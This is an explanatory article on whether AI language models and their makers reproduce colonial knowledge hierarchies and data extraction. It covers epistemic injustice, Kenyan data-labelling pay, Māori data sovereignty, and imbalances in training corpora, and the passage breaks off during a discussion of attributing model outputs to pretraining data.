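# Historical extraction and knowledge hierarchies in AI systems, and how to detect them in model outputs

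## What would it mean for an AI system to reproduce a knowledge hierarchy?

A knowledge hierarchy treats some people's knowledge as general truth and other people's as local, inferior or not knowledge at all. European colonial rule set up many such hierarchies and left a lopsided published record. People in some regions wrote most of the books, maps and scientific papers, while people in other regions appear in them mostly as subjects of study. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from that record. Since the late 2010s, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists have asked whether AI systems reproduce these hierarchies, and whether the companies that build them repeat colonial extraction, taking data, knowledge or labour from a group while control and most of the benefit go elsewhere.

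### Coloniality

Colonialism in the strict sense was a political order, and it has ended almost everywhere. Coloniality is the ranking of peoples, economies and forms of knowledge that colonial rule set up and that outlasted it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano gave the word this meaning. His *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007) takes the conquest of the Americas as the extreme case. The colonizers expropriated what the conquered knew about mining, agriculture and engineering, but repressed their ways of producing and recording knowledge, so that the survivors could express themselves formally only in the rulers' cultural patterns. Quijano thinks this repression went less far in Asia, where the old high cultures survived in a subordinate position, and in Africa, where much of the art survived but Europeans classed it as "exotic".

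The coloniality of knowledge is the part of this ranking that determines who counts as a knower. Quijano argues that Europeans came to see themselves as knowers and everyone else as objects of knowledge. He cites anthropology as evidence. Western scholars have long studied other cultures, but studies in the other direction hardly exist except as parody, such as the well-known one about the rituals of the "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards).

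The Argentine theorist Walter Mignolo sums up the point in a slogan: "the first world has knowledge, the third world has culture". In *Epistemic Disobedience, Independent Thought and De-Colonial Freedom*, Mignolo (2009) notes that academics expect a scholar from Latin America to talk about Latin America, while a scholar from Germany may talk about theory. He calls the pretence of speaking from nowhere the "zero point", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Santiago Castro-Gómez. He also draws on Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, who compared African science to the trade in raw materials because African countries supply the data, and laboratories in Europe and the United States, where the journals are also based, process them.

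### Epistemic injustice

A second vocabulary comes from English-language philosophy, where "epistemic injustice" means a wrong done to people as knowers. In the central case, which Fricker (2007) describes in *Testimonial Injustice*, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. This wrongs the speaker and may cause the hearer to miss something true.

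The search for Sir John Franklin is a colonial example. Franklin took two Royal Navy ships, HMS Erebus and HMS Terror, into the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s and vanished with all his men. In 1854 John Rae, who was searching on behalf of the Hudson's Bay Company, brought home an account he had collected from Inuit. They told him that other Inuit had seen about forty white men heading south and had later found about thirty bodies. Rae concluded from their description of the corpses and the cooking kettles that the last survivors had eaten their dead.

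In *The Lost Arctic Voyagers*, the novelist Charles Dickens (1854) tried to refute that conclusion. Some of his arguments would count against any witness: the story was second-hand, it had passed through an interpreter, and the gestures were ambiguous. But he also held that even the most ordinary report from the Inuit called for great caution. He called their account "the vague babble of savages" and suggested that they might have murdered the sailors themselves, since he believed all savages to be treacherous at heart. Yet he accepted that Franklin's men were dead because he was satisfied by the "mute but solemn testimony" of the spoons and other relics Rae had brought back. His doubt about the Inuit account was unjust to the extent that it rested on who the witnesses were.

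Inuit also had knowledge of where the ships lay. According to Parks Canada's *Inuit traditional knowledge*, an Inuk named Inukpujijuk pointed out the position of one wreck on a chart that belonged to the American searcher Charles Francis Hall, who was collecting oral histories in the 1860s. In 2014 a Canadian team found Erebus close to that place, after six years of sonar work in a search area that Inuit oral history had outlined. (The find says nothing about cannibalism, and Dickens had not disputed the position of any ship.)

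Fricker's other main type is hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack accepted concepts for their own experience because their group has had little part in shaping the concepts that society shares. Before activists coined the phrase "sexual harassment", a woman who suffered it could struggle to make an official understand what had happened to her. The idea fits colonial cases less well. Inuit in 1854 had concepts for what they had seen, but no audience in London was prepared to use them.

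Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, wants to reserve testimonial injustice for honest misjudgements clouded by prejudice. A language model may not be able to commit that wrong, since it is far from clear that it judges anybody. But Fricker accepts an extension by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who imagines a court whose list of expert witnesses has not been updated for years. The court keeps calling the same old white men, and other qualified people go unheard, though nobody intended it. A language model resembles that list more than it resembles a person such as Dickens, and the comparison requires no theory about what goes on in a machine's mind.

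### How decolonial theory came to AI

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), two of whose three authors worked at the London AI company DeepMind, brought these ideas to AI researchers. It proposed the term "algorithmic coloniality" and divided it into three forms. Algorithmic oppression is the use of automated decisions to keep one group under another, and the paper's examples include predictive policing in New Delhi. Algorithmic exploitation covers the use of low-paid workers to label data and the testing of products on people with little legal protection. The paper cites Cambridge Analytica, which tried its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. Algorithmic dispossession concerns who writes the rules. In 2019, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because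 they did not see their interests reflected in it.

They mostly propose that developers change how they work, by examining the assumptions and power relations in their own technical practice, learning from the communities they usually instruct, and building political solidarity with them. They also warn that their own approach has risks. Dividing the world into centres and peripheries can reduce people's lives to "West and the rest", and theorists can end up speaking for the oppressed.

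The paper counts a case as a "site of coloniality" if it shows a structural inequality that can be placed in a colonial history. This standard suits the paper's purpose of foresight, since it is a reasonable way to decide where to look for harm. But it is a weak test of cause, because many present inequalities can be placed in a colonial history whether or not that history produced them.

None of the paper's five sites concerns machine-generated text. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) apply Fricker's vocabulary to such text in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. They describe models that repeat prejudiced views from their training data, people who use models to fabricate such views, models that lack the concepts to interpret some groups' experience, and unequal access to knowledge through AI. They add that the harm depends partly on users, who may trust a fluent machine over people with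 first-hand knowledge. Mollema (2025) goes further in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* and argues that language models gradually erase non-Western ways of making sense of the world. He also points out that data labelling is knowledge work, since workers sort images under concepts and judge whether answers are true, and that these workers get no credit in the finished product.

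### How a language model is made

Most disputes about cause turn on the stage of production at which a bias enters, so the stages matter.

1. Developers collect text: web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code. They then filter it, removing duplicates, spam and whatever their software rates as low quality, and they decide how much weight each source and language gets.
2. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict this text. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable.
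3. In post-training, developers tune the model on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. This stage turns a predictor of text into an assistant with a manner and a set of priorities.
4. In use, the model receives a prompt. It contains the user's question, usually some instructions from the company, and sometimes pages that a search tool has fetched. The model produces its answer token by token, and a sampling rule picks each token from the probabilities.

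The quantity that pretraining makes as small as possible is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Every token in the collection adds one term to the sum. An account of the Franklin search that fills a thousand documents therefore pulls on the weights far more often than an account that fills one, unless the developers' filtering and weighting change the proportions. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to who was there.

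Inuit testimony about the wrecks could drop out at any of these stages. It can enter the collection only if somebody wrote it down and put it online. A filter might discard the pages in Inuktitut. The people who rate answers in post-training might prefer a short reply that names a government agency. And a user who asks "Who found HMS Erebus?" will probably get a different answer from one who asks "How did the searchers know where to look?"

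### Three claims that often travel together

Writers on this subject tend to make three claims together: that companies build AI by extraction, that its outputs are hierarchical, and that this hierarchy comes from colonial history. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), for example, describes institutions in the Global North that take language data from communities in the South and sell the resulting tools back to them. It also says that commercial language technology still relies on translations and grammars by colonial-era missionaries, and that models will probably replicate and amplify the attitudes in their training text. All of these claims may be true, but no single kind of evidence could establish them all.

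The extraction claim depends on who supplied the data and labour, whether they consented, what they earned, and who now controls the product. Model outputs are not evidence for or against it. A company could pay every contributor well for a library of Victorian travel writing and still produce a model that repeats Victorian assumptions about whose knowledge counts.

Testing the output claim requires an audit, a systematic set of queries designed to reveal a pattern in a model's answers. If those answers consistently treat Inuit witnesses as less credible than English ones on the same evidence, the model's outputs are hierarchical regardless of the pattern's origin, so the claim requires no historical evidence.

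The inheritance claim is the hardest to establish because it depends on two causal links. The first is that colonial rule, and not merely population or present wealth, produced the imbalance in the published record. The second is that this imbalance, and not post-training or the wording of the prompt, produced the pattern in the model's answers. The best evidence for the second link comes from changing the training text while holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the answers change.

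Theoretical papers often skip this work. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) argues that training collections intensify the coloniality of knowledge through the models' probabilistic logic. It illustrates this with Roe's 2024 experiment, in which the image generator DALL-E 3 left out or marginalized non-Western traditions when asked to picture anthropological concepts. The paper then extends the result to text, but the experiment is evidence only about one image generator's outputs. It does not isolate the cause, and language models need separate tests.

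### Four patterns to look for

An audit has to look for specific patterns, and four cover most of what researchers have tried to measure. The table illustrates all four with invented answers about the Franklin search.

| Pattern | What it could look like | What a test could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The answer states that nobody had any idea where the ships lay before the sonar surveys | Accuracy on questions about Inuit informants and about naval officers |
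| Lower valuation | An Inuit report is "legend"; a sailor's report, equally second-hand, is "evidence" | Ratings of one statement under two speakers' names |
| Missing credit | The answer gives the position Inukpujijuk pointed out and names only Hall | How often answers name each contributor |
| Unequal framing | The facts are right, but the British explore and decide while Inuit are part of the scenery | Who acts, who explains, and whose account has authority |

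Framing, the way an answer assigns agency, causes and authority, is the pattern a fact-checker will miss. Edward Said's *Orientalism* is the classic study of it in European writing. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports that the models it examined presented African scholars as objects of development discourse rather than as theorists of it, in fluent, plausible text with no obvious slurs. This repeats the division between subject and object that Quijano described. Missing knowledge also needs care, because a single question cannot show whether a model left out the Inuit because it had learned nothing about them or because it did not bring up what it had learned.

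### Biased compared with what?

Calling a difference found in an audit a bias requires a baseline, a standard for judging the output. Under the equal-treatment baseline, a model should respond the same way to an Inuk and an Englishman who offer the same evidence. Under the real-world baseline, its answers should match what actually happened, including how much Inuit knowledge contributed to finding Erebus. Under the published-record baseline, its answers should credit Inuit about as often as its training texts do. The same answer can meet one baseline and fail another, so many arguments about whether a model is biased depend on which baseline is used.

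Amplification means that a model's output is more unequal than the record it learned from. If 80 of every 100 documents about the discovery credit only the archaeologists, and 20 credit Inuit as well, a model whose answers split 80 to 20 has reproduced the record, while one whose answers split 97 to 3 has amplified it. This can happen without any further prejudice, since a sampling rule that always chose the more likely version would turn 80 to 20 into 100 to 0. Kay and colleagues use the word more loosely, to include the size of a model's audience and users' trust in it. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) asserts that current proprietary models over-represent mainstream knowledge by amplifying whatever is most common in their training data. Testing that claim requires counting how often each version appears in the answers and in the training text, which the companies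 that sell these models seldom let outsiders see.

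## Do AI developers repeat colonial extraction when they gather data and labour?

The most literal version of the charge concerns AI's supply chain. Africa produces about 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal that electronics makers need, and workers in cities such as Nairobi label data. Most of the well-paid engineers work in a few Western technology hubs, and most of the profit goes to the companies that employ them. Some scholars call this a colonial supply chain because it resembles the division of labour that Quijano described in the colonial Americas, where white people earned wages and held office while others worked as serfs or slaves. Wage labour later spread across much of the colonized world, but the ranking of places and tasks survived. On this view, AI companies can repeat the colonial pattern without intending to, because they look for cheap minerals and clerical work, and colonial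 history helps determine where they find them.

In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022), the media scholars Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now treat human life as European powers treated the land they seized, as a resource that was there for the taking. They call this data colonialism, and they regard it as a new stage of colonialism, not a metaphor. A conversation or a jog becomes data only when somebody builds a system to record it, and whoever builds the system sets the terms. In their account, this can happen anywhere, with China and the West as its two poles, but its effects are worse in places still affected by the older colonialism. In *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities* (2024), they extend the claim to language models, whose makers treat "everything humanity has produced to date as fodder".

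The historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni is more concerned with who gets to develop theories. In *The Dynamics of Epistemological Decolonisation in the 21st Century*, he writes that African scholars have largely worked as "hunter-gatherers" of raw data. Institutions in Europe and North America turn the data into theories, which African universities then import.

*On the Universality of Science and Technology* (Hountondji, 1987) compares African science with the trade in raw materials. It divides research into collecting data, interpreting them and applying the results. The colonies collected data and did a little of the application, but they had no laboratories to interpret the data, just as they had no factories to process their own cotton. After independence they gained laboratories and did some of the processing themselves. But the research still answered questions that mattered to Western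 science, and Hountondji thought the North kept its monopoly on theory.

A data-labelling office in Nairobi fits that later stage rather well. Its workers do skilled processing locally, such as judging which of two answers is better, while a client abroad decides what to build, trains the model and owns it.

### Who does the data work, and for how much

Some of the best evidence concerns Sama, a data-labelling company with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Its clients have included Meta and Microsoft. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, or roughly $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers, found that Sama paid on time and above the legal minimum, but below independent estimates of a living wage. Sama's own living-wage estimate left dependants out of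 the cost of food. As of October 2025 Sama gave no one a permanent contract, even after several years of service.

Workers who earn their living from several platforms are harder to count. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers that the pay-research organization ran with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group. Respondents were about 27 on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the previous month, women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) from their main employer or platform, and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). Most made at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned enough to meet WageIndicator's estimate of living and working costs. These figures cannot be treated as national averages because the survey was small and voluntary, and it went out while more than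 1,000 people were losing their jobs through Meta's withdrawal from Kenya.

Contracts between AI companies and their suppliers are usually private, so it is hard to tell how much of the money reaches workers. Sama's work for OpenAI, which began in 2021, is an exception. According to documents described by the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker. The workers got between $1.50 and $2 of that before tax, or 12 to 16 cents of each dollar. Sama calls this a fair wage for the region, and the company had to cover managers and offices from the rest. Nobody can calculate how much of ChatGPT's later revenue came from this work.

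Some data work pays far better. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires rates of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, about thirteen times Sama's lowest rate. If this is accurate, very low pay is not a technical necessity. For specialist work, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) reported a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, but only 18% of the jobs on that board were open to applicants worldwide. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to earnings, because workers may wait days for a task.

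The gap only partly follows the divide between North and South, though. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, data workers in the United States also complain of low wages and unpaid training. Some employers are also non-Western. The Decoder reports that Chinese AI companies recruit Kenyans through WhatsApp groups, without contracts, for about $5.42 a shift. Shifts last up to 12 hours, and the longest pay about 45 cents an hour.

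### Who may train on Māori speech?

AI companies also need text and recordings, but they can find little of either online for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, warn in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) that collecting more can repeat old abuses. They argue that engineers tend to treat a language as a supply of data, whereas its speakers may believe it belongs to them. A language may be scarce online because a colonial government kept it out of courts and schools.

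For generations, schools in New Zealand taught in English, and many teachers beat children for speaking Māori, the country's Indigenous language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, has spent decades recording elders who grew up with the language. In 2018 it wanted software that could transcribe this archive, so it held a competition that asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had recorded more than 300 hours of speech, and Te Hiku used the recordings to train its own speech-recognition model.

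Outside companies then took an interest, including the American firm Lionbridge, which was offering $45 for each hour of recorded Māori. Te Hiku refused to sell, and its leaders objected that people whose society had beaten the language out of their grandparents now wanted to sell it back to them as a service. They wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under it, Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them and lets others use them only for projects that benefit Māori.

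In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI's technical paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku's staff said they did not know where the audio came from or who had given OpenAI the right to use it, and called the model another case of colonization.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI used Te Hiku's archive. The figure of 1,381 hours is also doubtful, because OpenAI reported in its paper that most of its Welsh translation data was English speech mislabelled by software, and the Māori figure may contain the same error. But Te Hiku's complaint does not depend on the exact number. Copyright generally protects particular recordings and gives a people no rights over its language, so OpenAI could have obtained a licence from every uploader without asking Māori as a group.

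The opposing case has some weight, because a free model that transcribes Māori could help learners, including those with no connection to Te Hiku. Some speakers may welcome it, and no single organization clearly represents all of them.

### The CARE principles

Indigenous researchers have tried to turn objections like Te Hiku's into general rules. The best known are the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They respond to an earlier set of rules for scientific data called FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable). FAIR makes data easier to share, but does not ask who had the right to share them or who gains. CARE adds four requirements:

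- Collective benefit. The community as a whole should gain from the use of its data. A prize for the person who reads the most phrases would not be enough.
- Authority to control. Indigenous peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent, and to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge.
- Responsibility. Whoever works with the data should be able to show how that work supports the community, for instance by training its own engineers.
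- Ethics. The community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody foresaw. Records that travel with the data should state where they came from and what limits apply.

Whisper might meet the first requirement reasonably well, since it is free to use. It fails the second if OpenAI took the recordings without asking. Te Hiku tried to meet both with its licence, but the licence also kept its recordings from some people who would have put them to good use.

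CARE has no legal force of its own, and it leaves open who may consent on a community's behalf. It is also much easier to apply to a labelled archive than to a web crawl of billions of pages, where the developer may not know whose knowledge it has collected.

### Where the comparison with colonialism breaks down

The media scholars Segura and Waisbord reject the label "data colonialism" in favour of "data extractivism" because colonial rule rested on conquest. Andean villagers whom Spain drafted into the silver mines of Potosí, for example, were not free to leave. Couldry and Mejias concede that physical violence plays a smaller part today, but reply that colonialism never had a single method and that violence partly gave way to law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. In their view, the conviction that a few people were entitled to the world's resources stayed the same.

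That reply keeps the label but broadens it. If the conviction is what matters, a driver in Ohio whose insurer tracks his braking is being colonized in much the same sense as a labeller in Nairobi, and the word no longer identifies anything special about Nairobi. Zimeta (2023) stays closer to the history in *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential*, pointing out that European colonizers also suppressed and controlled whole populations so that the extraction could continue. A company that pays badly in Kenya differs in this respect because it does not govern the country.

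Couldry and Mejias also discuss the sociologist Antonio Casilli's warning that loose talk of colonialism casts people in former colonies as mere victims. That description does not fit Kenyan data workers, who have taken Meta and Sama to court. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on the Data Labelers Association's campaign against low pay.

Paid work under contract is also different from forced labour. Sama's employees have written contracts and earn more than the legal minimum. Defenders of the comparison can rightly answer that colonial economies paid wages too, and that a graduate with no other offer will accept almost any terms. These points show that a contract can be unfair even if the worker consents to it, but they do not make it forced labour. Unpaid overtime is equally wrong in a country that was never colonized. Some workers have alleged conditions at outsourcing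 companies that carry a risk of forced labour or trafficking, and those specific accusations need evidence case by case.

I think the ability to copy data weakens the comparison with colonial extraction less than it seems to. Potosí lost the silver that was taken away, whereas Te Hiku still has its recordings no matter who else obtains a copy. But the raw data Hountondji described could be copied too. A healer still knew a remedy after a botanist wrote it down, but the colony lacked the means to interpret such knowledge and develop it for its own purposes. When a community's recordings are copied, it likewise loses control over who uses them, along with the bargaining power that came from being the only supplier. And if the material was meant to be private, no one can make it private again.

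The colonial analogy holds up best for the division of labour, in which some places supply data and routine work while others process these inputs, own the result and set the terms. Conquest and forced labour mostly have no counterpart in AI development.

It is unclear whether colonial history caused this division. Outside the United States, the largest concentrations of online piecework have been in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines. All five are former colonies, but they are also populous countries with low wages, and in most of them many graduates know English. English is partly a colonial legacy, so these explanations overlap. China never colonised Kenya, yet Chinese companies hire workers there, which suggests that an employer needs no colonial tie of its own to take advantage of cheap labour. Comparing former colonies with equally poor countries that were never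 colonised would help, but there are very few such countries.

### What a model's answers can reveal

A model's answers contain some evidence about where its knowledge came from. If a model transcribes Māori well, it almost certainly learned from Māori speakers. If it reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, the passage was probably in its training data. If it explains a community's practice without naming the community, an audit can record the missing credit.

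But a model's outputs don't show whether people consented, what they were paid or who owns the data. If one developer licensed Te Hiku's recordings, another copied them without permission, and both trained identical models, the models would produce the same transcripts. Only the contracts and the records of the data's origin would differ.

Documents can also mislead, so fieldwork matters. Fairwork combined public records and evidence from Sama's managers with interviews of 32 workers. Sama had introduced measures to end unpaid overtime in 2023, but the interviews two years later showed that some compulsory meetings and time spent correcting earlier tasks could still go unpaid. Sama then changed its overtime policy. The interviews were limited too, because Sama refused access to its sites and would not approve a company-wide survey, and the 32 volunteers were not a representative sample.

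Kenyan labellers say that Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off their accounts in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Scale AI told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for every completed task. Payment records could settle this dispute, but questioning a model could not.

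## How does an unequal published record shape what a model says?

The published record is more or less unequal depending on what one counts, and the ranking of countries has changed a good deal since colonial rule ended.

### Who publishes research

Counts of research usually come from Scopus, a commercial index of journals and conference papers. *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, a report from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, used Scopus to count 3.3 million science and engineering articles in 2023. Chinese institutions produced 28% of them, American ones 13% and Indian ones 7%. In 2002, American institutions produced 28% and Chinese ones 6%. Colonial rule did not fix the order permanently. Britain published three times as many articles as India in 2002, but by 2023 India published more than twice as many as Britain.

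Africa's position has improved much less. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can Africa own its data future?* puts the continent's share of scientific publications at 1.5% in 2002 and 3.25% in 2019. About 18% of the world's people live there.

Part of that gap comes from which papers get counted. NCSES includes only papers with English titles and abstracts, and Scopus covers only the journals it has accepted. Mahmud et al. (2025) identified 2,229 African journals and found 7.8% of them in Scopus. Nigeria publishes 44.5% of all African journals, but South Africa publishes more than 70% of the African journals in Scopus and its main rival, Web of Science. Times Higher Education's *Africa's journals struggle to compete on unequal playing field* describes how journals get trapped outside the indexes, because an index admits a journal only if papers in indexed journals regularly cite it, and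 established researchers prefer not to publish in a journal that no index covers.

Large bodies of research exist outside these indexes. *How the Global South is reshaping scholarly communication* lists a Latin American platform with about 479,000 articles and a Chinese national repository with more than 26 million. A developer could train a model on either, since models can learn from text whether or not it is indexed. Indexing still matters indirectly, because researchers find and cite indexed papers more easily, and other people then repeat the findings in textbooks, news stories and encyclopedias.

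### Wikipedia and the web

Developers value Wikipedia because it is free, large and fairly reliable. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Wikipedia has active editions in 341 languages, 53 of them African. Those 53 editions hold less than 5% of its 65 million articles, about as many as the German edition alone. Afrikaans, which grew out of the Dutch of colonial settlers, is the second-largest African language on Wikipedia. It ranks ahead of Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language.

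The size of a Wikipedia edition does not show which subjects it covers. *African Science and Tech 'Missing' From Wikipedia*, an August 2025 news report, suggests that the English edition does not describe African science very well. In the report, the anthropologist Job Mwaura gives two explanations: foreign-owned journals do not favour African knowledge, and many African governments and universities have failed to fund research. Only the first explanation is clearly about whose knowledge is valued.

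Most training text comes from the wider web, often through Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of pages and gives the copies away. In early 2026, 29.7% of its pages were on European web domains, such as .de, and 0.6% were on African ones. These figures understate both continents' shares, since another 45% of pages were on .com and .net, which sites on any continent can use.

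Languages are easier to count than places. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6% of pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 collection were mainly in English, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic, although Arabic has far more speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly older page counts with the number of speakers. The last column below divides one share by the other, so 1 would mean that a language's share of pages equals its share of speakers.

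| Language | Share of world's speakers | Share of crawled pages | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.7 |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 3.6 |
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2 |

English has the most pages in total, but Japanese and German have more per speaker. Wealth probably explains much of this. Spanish is consistent with either wealth or empire as the explanation, because it was the language of an empire and most of its speakers now live in that empire's former colonies, which are poorer than Spain.

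English's share of the web is disputed. W3Techs (2026), which counts websites, found English on 49.7% of them in June. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) counted pages on the million most visited sites, accounted for multilingual sites, and got 22%. For language models, English's share of the crawl matters more than either estimate, since developers train on what the crawler collected.

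Training collections built from the crawl can be even more lopsided. FineWeb, a widely used English collection, contains more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Its companion, FineWeb-2, covers the other languages, in 1,868 combinations of language and script, and has just over 3 trillion words. A word often takes more than one token, so the real gap is less than fivefold. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 75 billion words in Dutch and 60 billion in Indonesian, the language of a former Dutch colony, although Indonesian has several times as many speakers.

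Collections of captioned images have a similar slant. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined four of them and found that the United States was the most frequently named country, accounting for 14% to 21% of the captions that the researchers could assign to a country.

### What nobody wrote down

All these figures describe text that exists, but much knowledge has only ever been passed on by word of mouth, so a crawler cannot collect it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* tries to measure the problem by scoring 7,613 languages on two scales. Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with how well parents pass the language on to their children. Digitality combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a large library of AI datasets and models, and an archive catalogue. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little presence on these platforms,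 while Icelandic has a large presence with only about 320,000 speakers.

The paper finds that about 2,000 languages, or 27% of the total, are in relatively good health offline but have very little online. It calls them "Invisible Giants" and says that they have millions of speakers. That cannot be true of most of them, because a language qualifies by scoring above the median for vitality and below it for digitality, and the median language has far fewer than a million speakers.

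Even when people wrote knowledge down, the writer was often an outsider. A model trained on Hall's notes of his talks with Inuit learns from their testimony, but in the words of an American who was searching for British ships and recorded the parts that interested him.

### From the page to the training collection

Suppose a Nigerian researcher publishes a paper on a local method of making cassava safe to eat, in a journal that Scopus does not cover. At each of several later steps, somebody has made a reasonable technical choice that could remove the paper.

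Common Crawl starts from a list of known addresses and follows links, so it easily misses pages that few others link to. Since October 2024 it has asked volunteers for addresses in languages other than English. Its engineer Thom Vaughan reported 67 contributors and just over 4,700 addresses, a small number beside the billions of pages in the crawl. Site owners can also block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) points out that some parts of the web block AI crawlers far more than others, which changes the mix of pages that those crawlers can collect.

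The next step, identifying the paper's language, is easy for English, but software does it poorly for languages such as Hausa and Yoruba. Common Crawl's own detector covers 160 languages. Common Crawl reports that when its staff and more than eighty native speakers tested eight detectors on real web text, the best scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed pages and false matches. A mislabeled page may end up in another language's collection or in none. The language shares above are affected by these errors, and *M-GATE* (2026) warns that they probably undercount languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya, which do not use the Latin alphabet.

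Then comes quality filtering. One common method trains a small language model on text that the developers trust, such as Wikipedia, and measures how badly it predicts each new page. The measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/n}$$

Here $L$ is the total prediction error defined earlier for pretraining and $n$ is the number of tokens on the page. Low perplexity means the page resembles the trusted text, and the filter removes pages whose perplexity is above a cut-off. A spam page has high perplexity, but so may an accurate page in a dialect that Wikipedia's editors do not write in.

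*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites work showing that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to keep writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. It also says that the usual sequence of language detection and filtering removes minority dialects and small languages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often under-represented and misrepresented in open training collections.

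Developers still have a good reason to filter. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, contains pages with high "educational quality". The dataset's developers had a language model rate half a million snippets, then trained a program that uses less computing power to extend those ratings to hundreds of millions more. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on other open web collections. But higher scores on such tests can hide worse performance elsewhere. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Pouget and colleagues in which restricting image-text data to English improved scores on Western-centred tests but made the model worse at understanding other cultures.

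Developers also filter out text that looks hateful or sexual. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four such filters on sentences from English web pages. Among sentences that mentioned Central Americans and were flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words flagged 99.3%, while two programs trained to detect abuse flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

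These numbers cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not mean that filters delete 99% of web text about Central America. The contrast between the filters suggests that many of the sentences contained sexual vocabulary, perhaps because of the kind of page they came from. The main worry is that the word list cannot distinguish a report on sex trafficking from a pornographic advertisement. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many of the 500 because the systems disagreed about them.

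Developers can also push the proportions the other way. The makers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, kept only the best-rated 10% or 33% of FineWeb-2 documents in 20 large languages (*Apertus*, 2025). For all other languages, they chose documents at random, without a quality score.

Finally, the cassava method has to appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn it. During pretraining, a model partly forgets a fact that does not reappear for a long time. Reviews, lecture notes and news stories repeat a finding from a well-known journal, whereas the Nigerian paper may appear only once.

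AI-written pages may widen this gap. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. If models mostly repeat what is already common, their output adds more copies of it to the next crawl.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

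Testing this prediction requires a model whose training text can be searched, which rules out the best-known chatbots. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, used OLMo-7B, a small open model, and its training dataset, Dolma. They call their method MEMOED, short for "memorization from pretraining document".

The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences that stated a neighbour's nationality and stopped just before saying what the neighbour liked to eat or was wearing. For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions on each topic, divided equally among prompts using "he", "she" and "my neighbor". The completions named 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different items of clothing.

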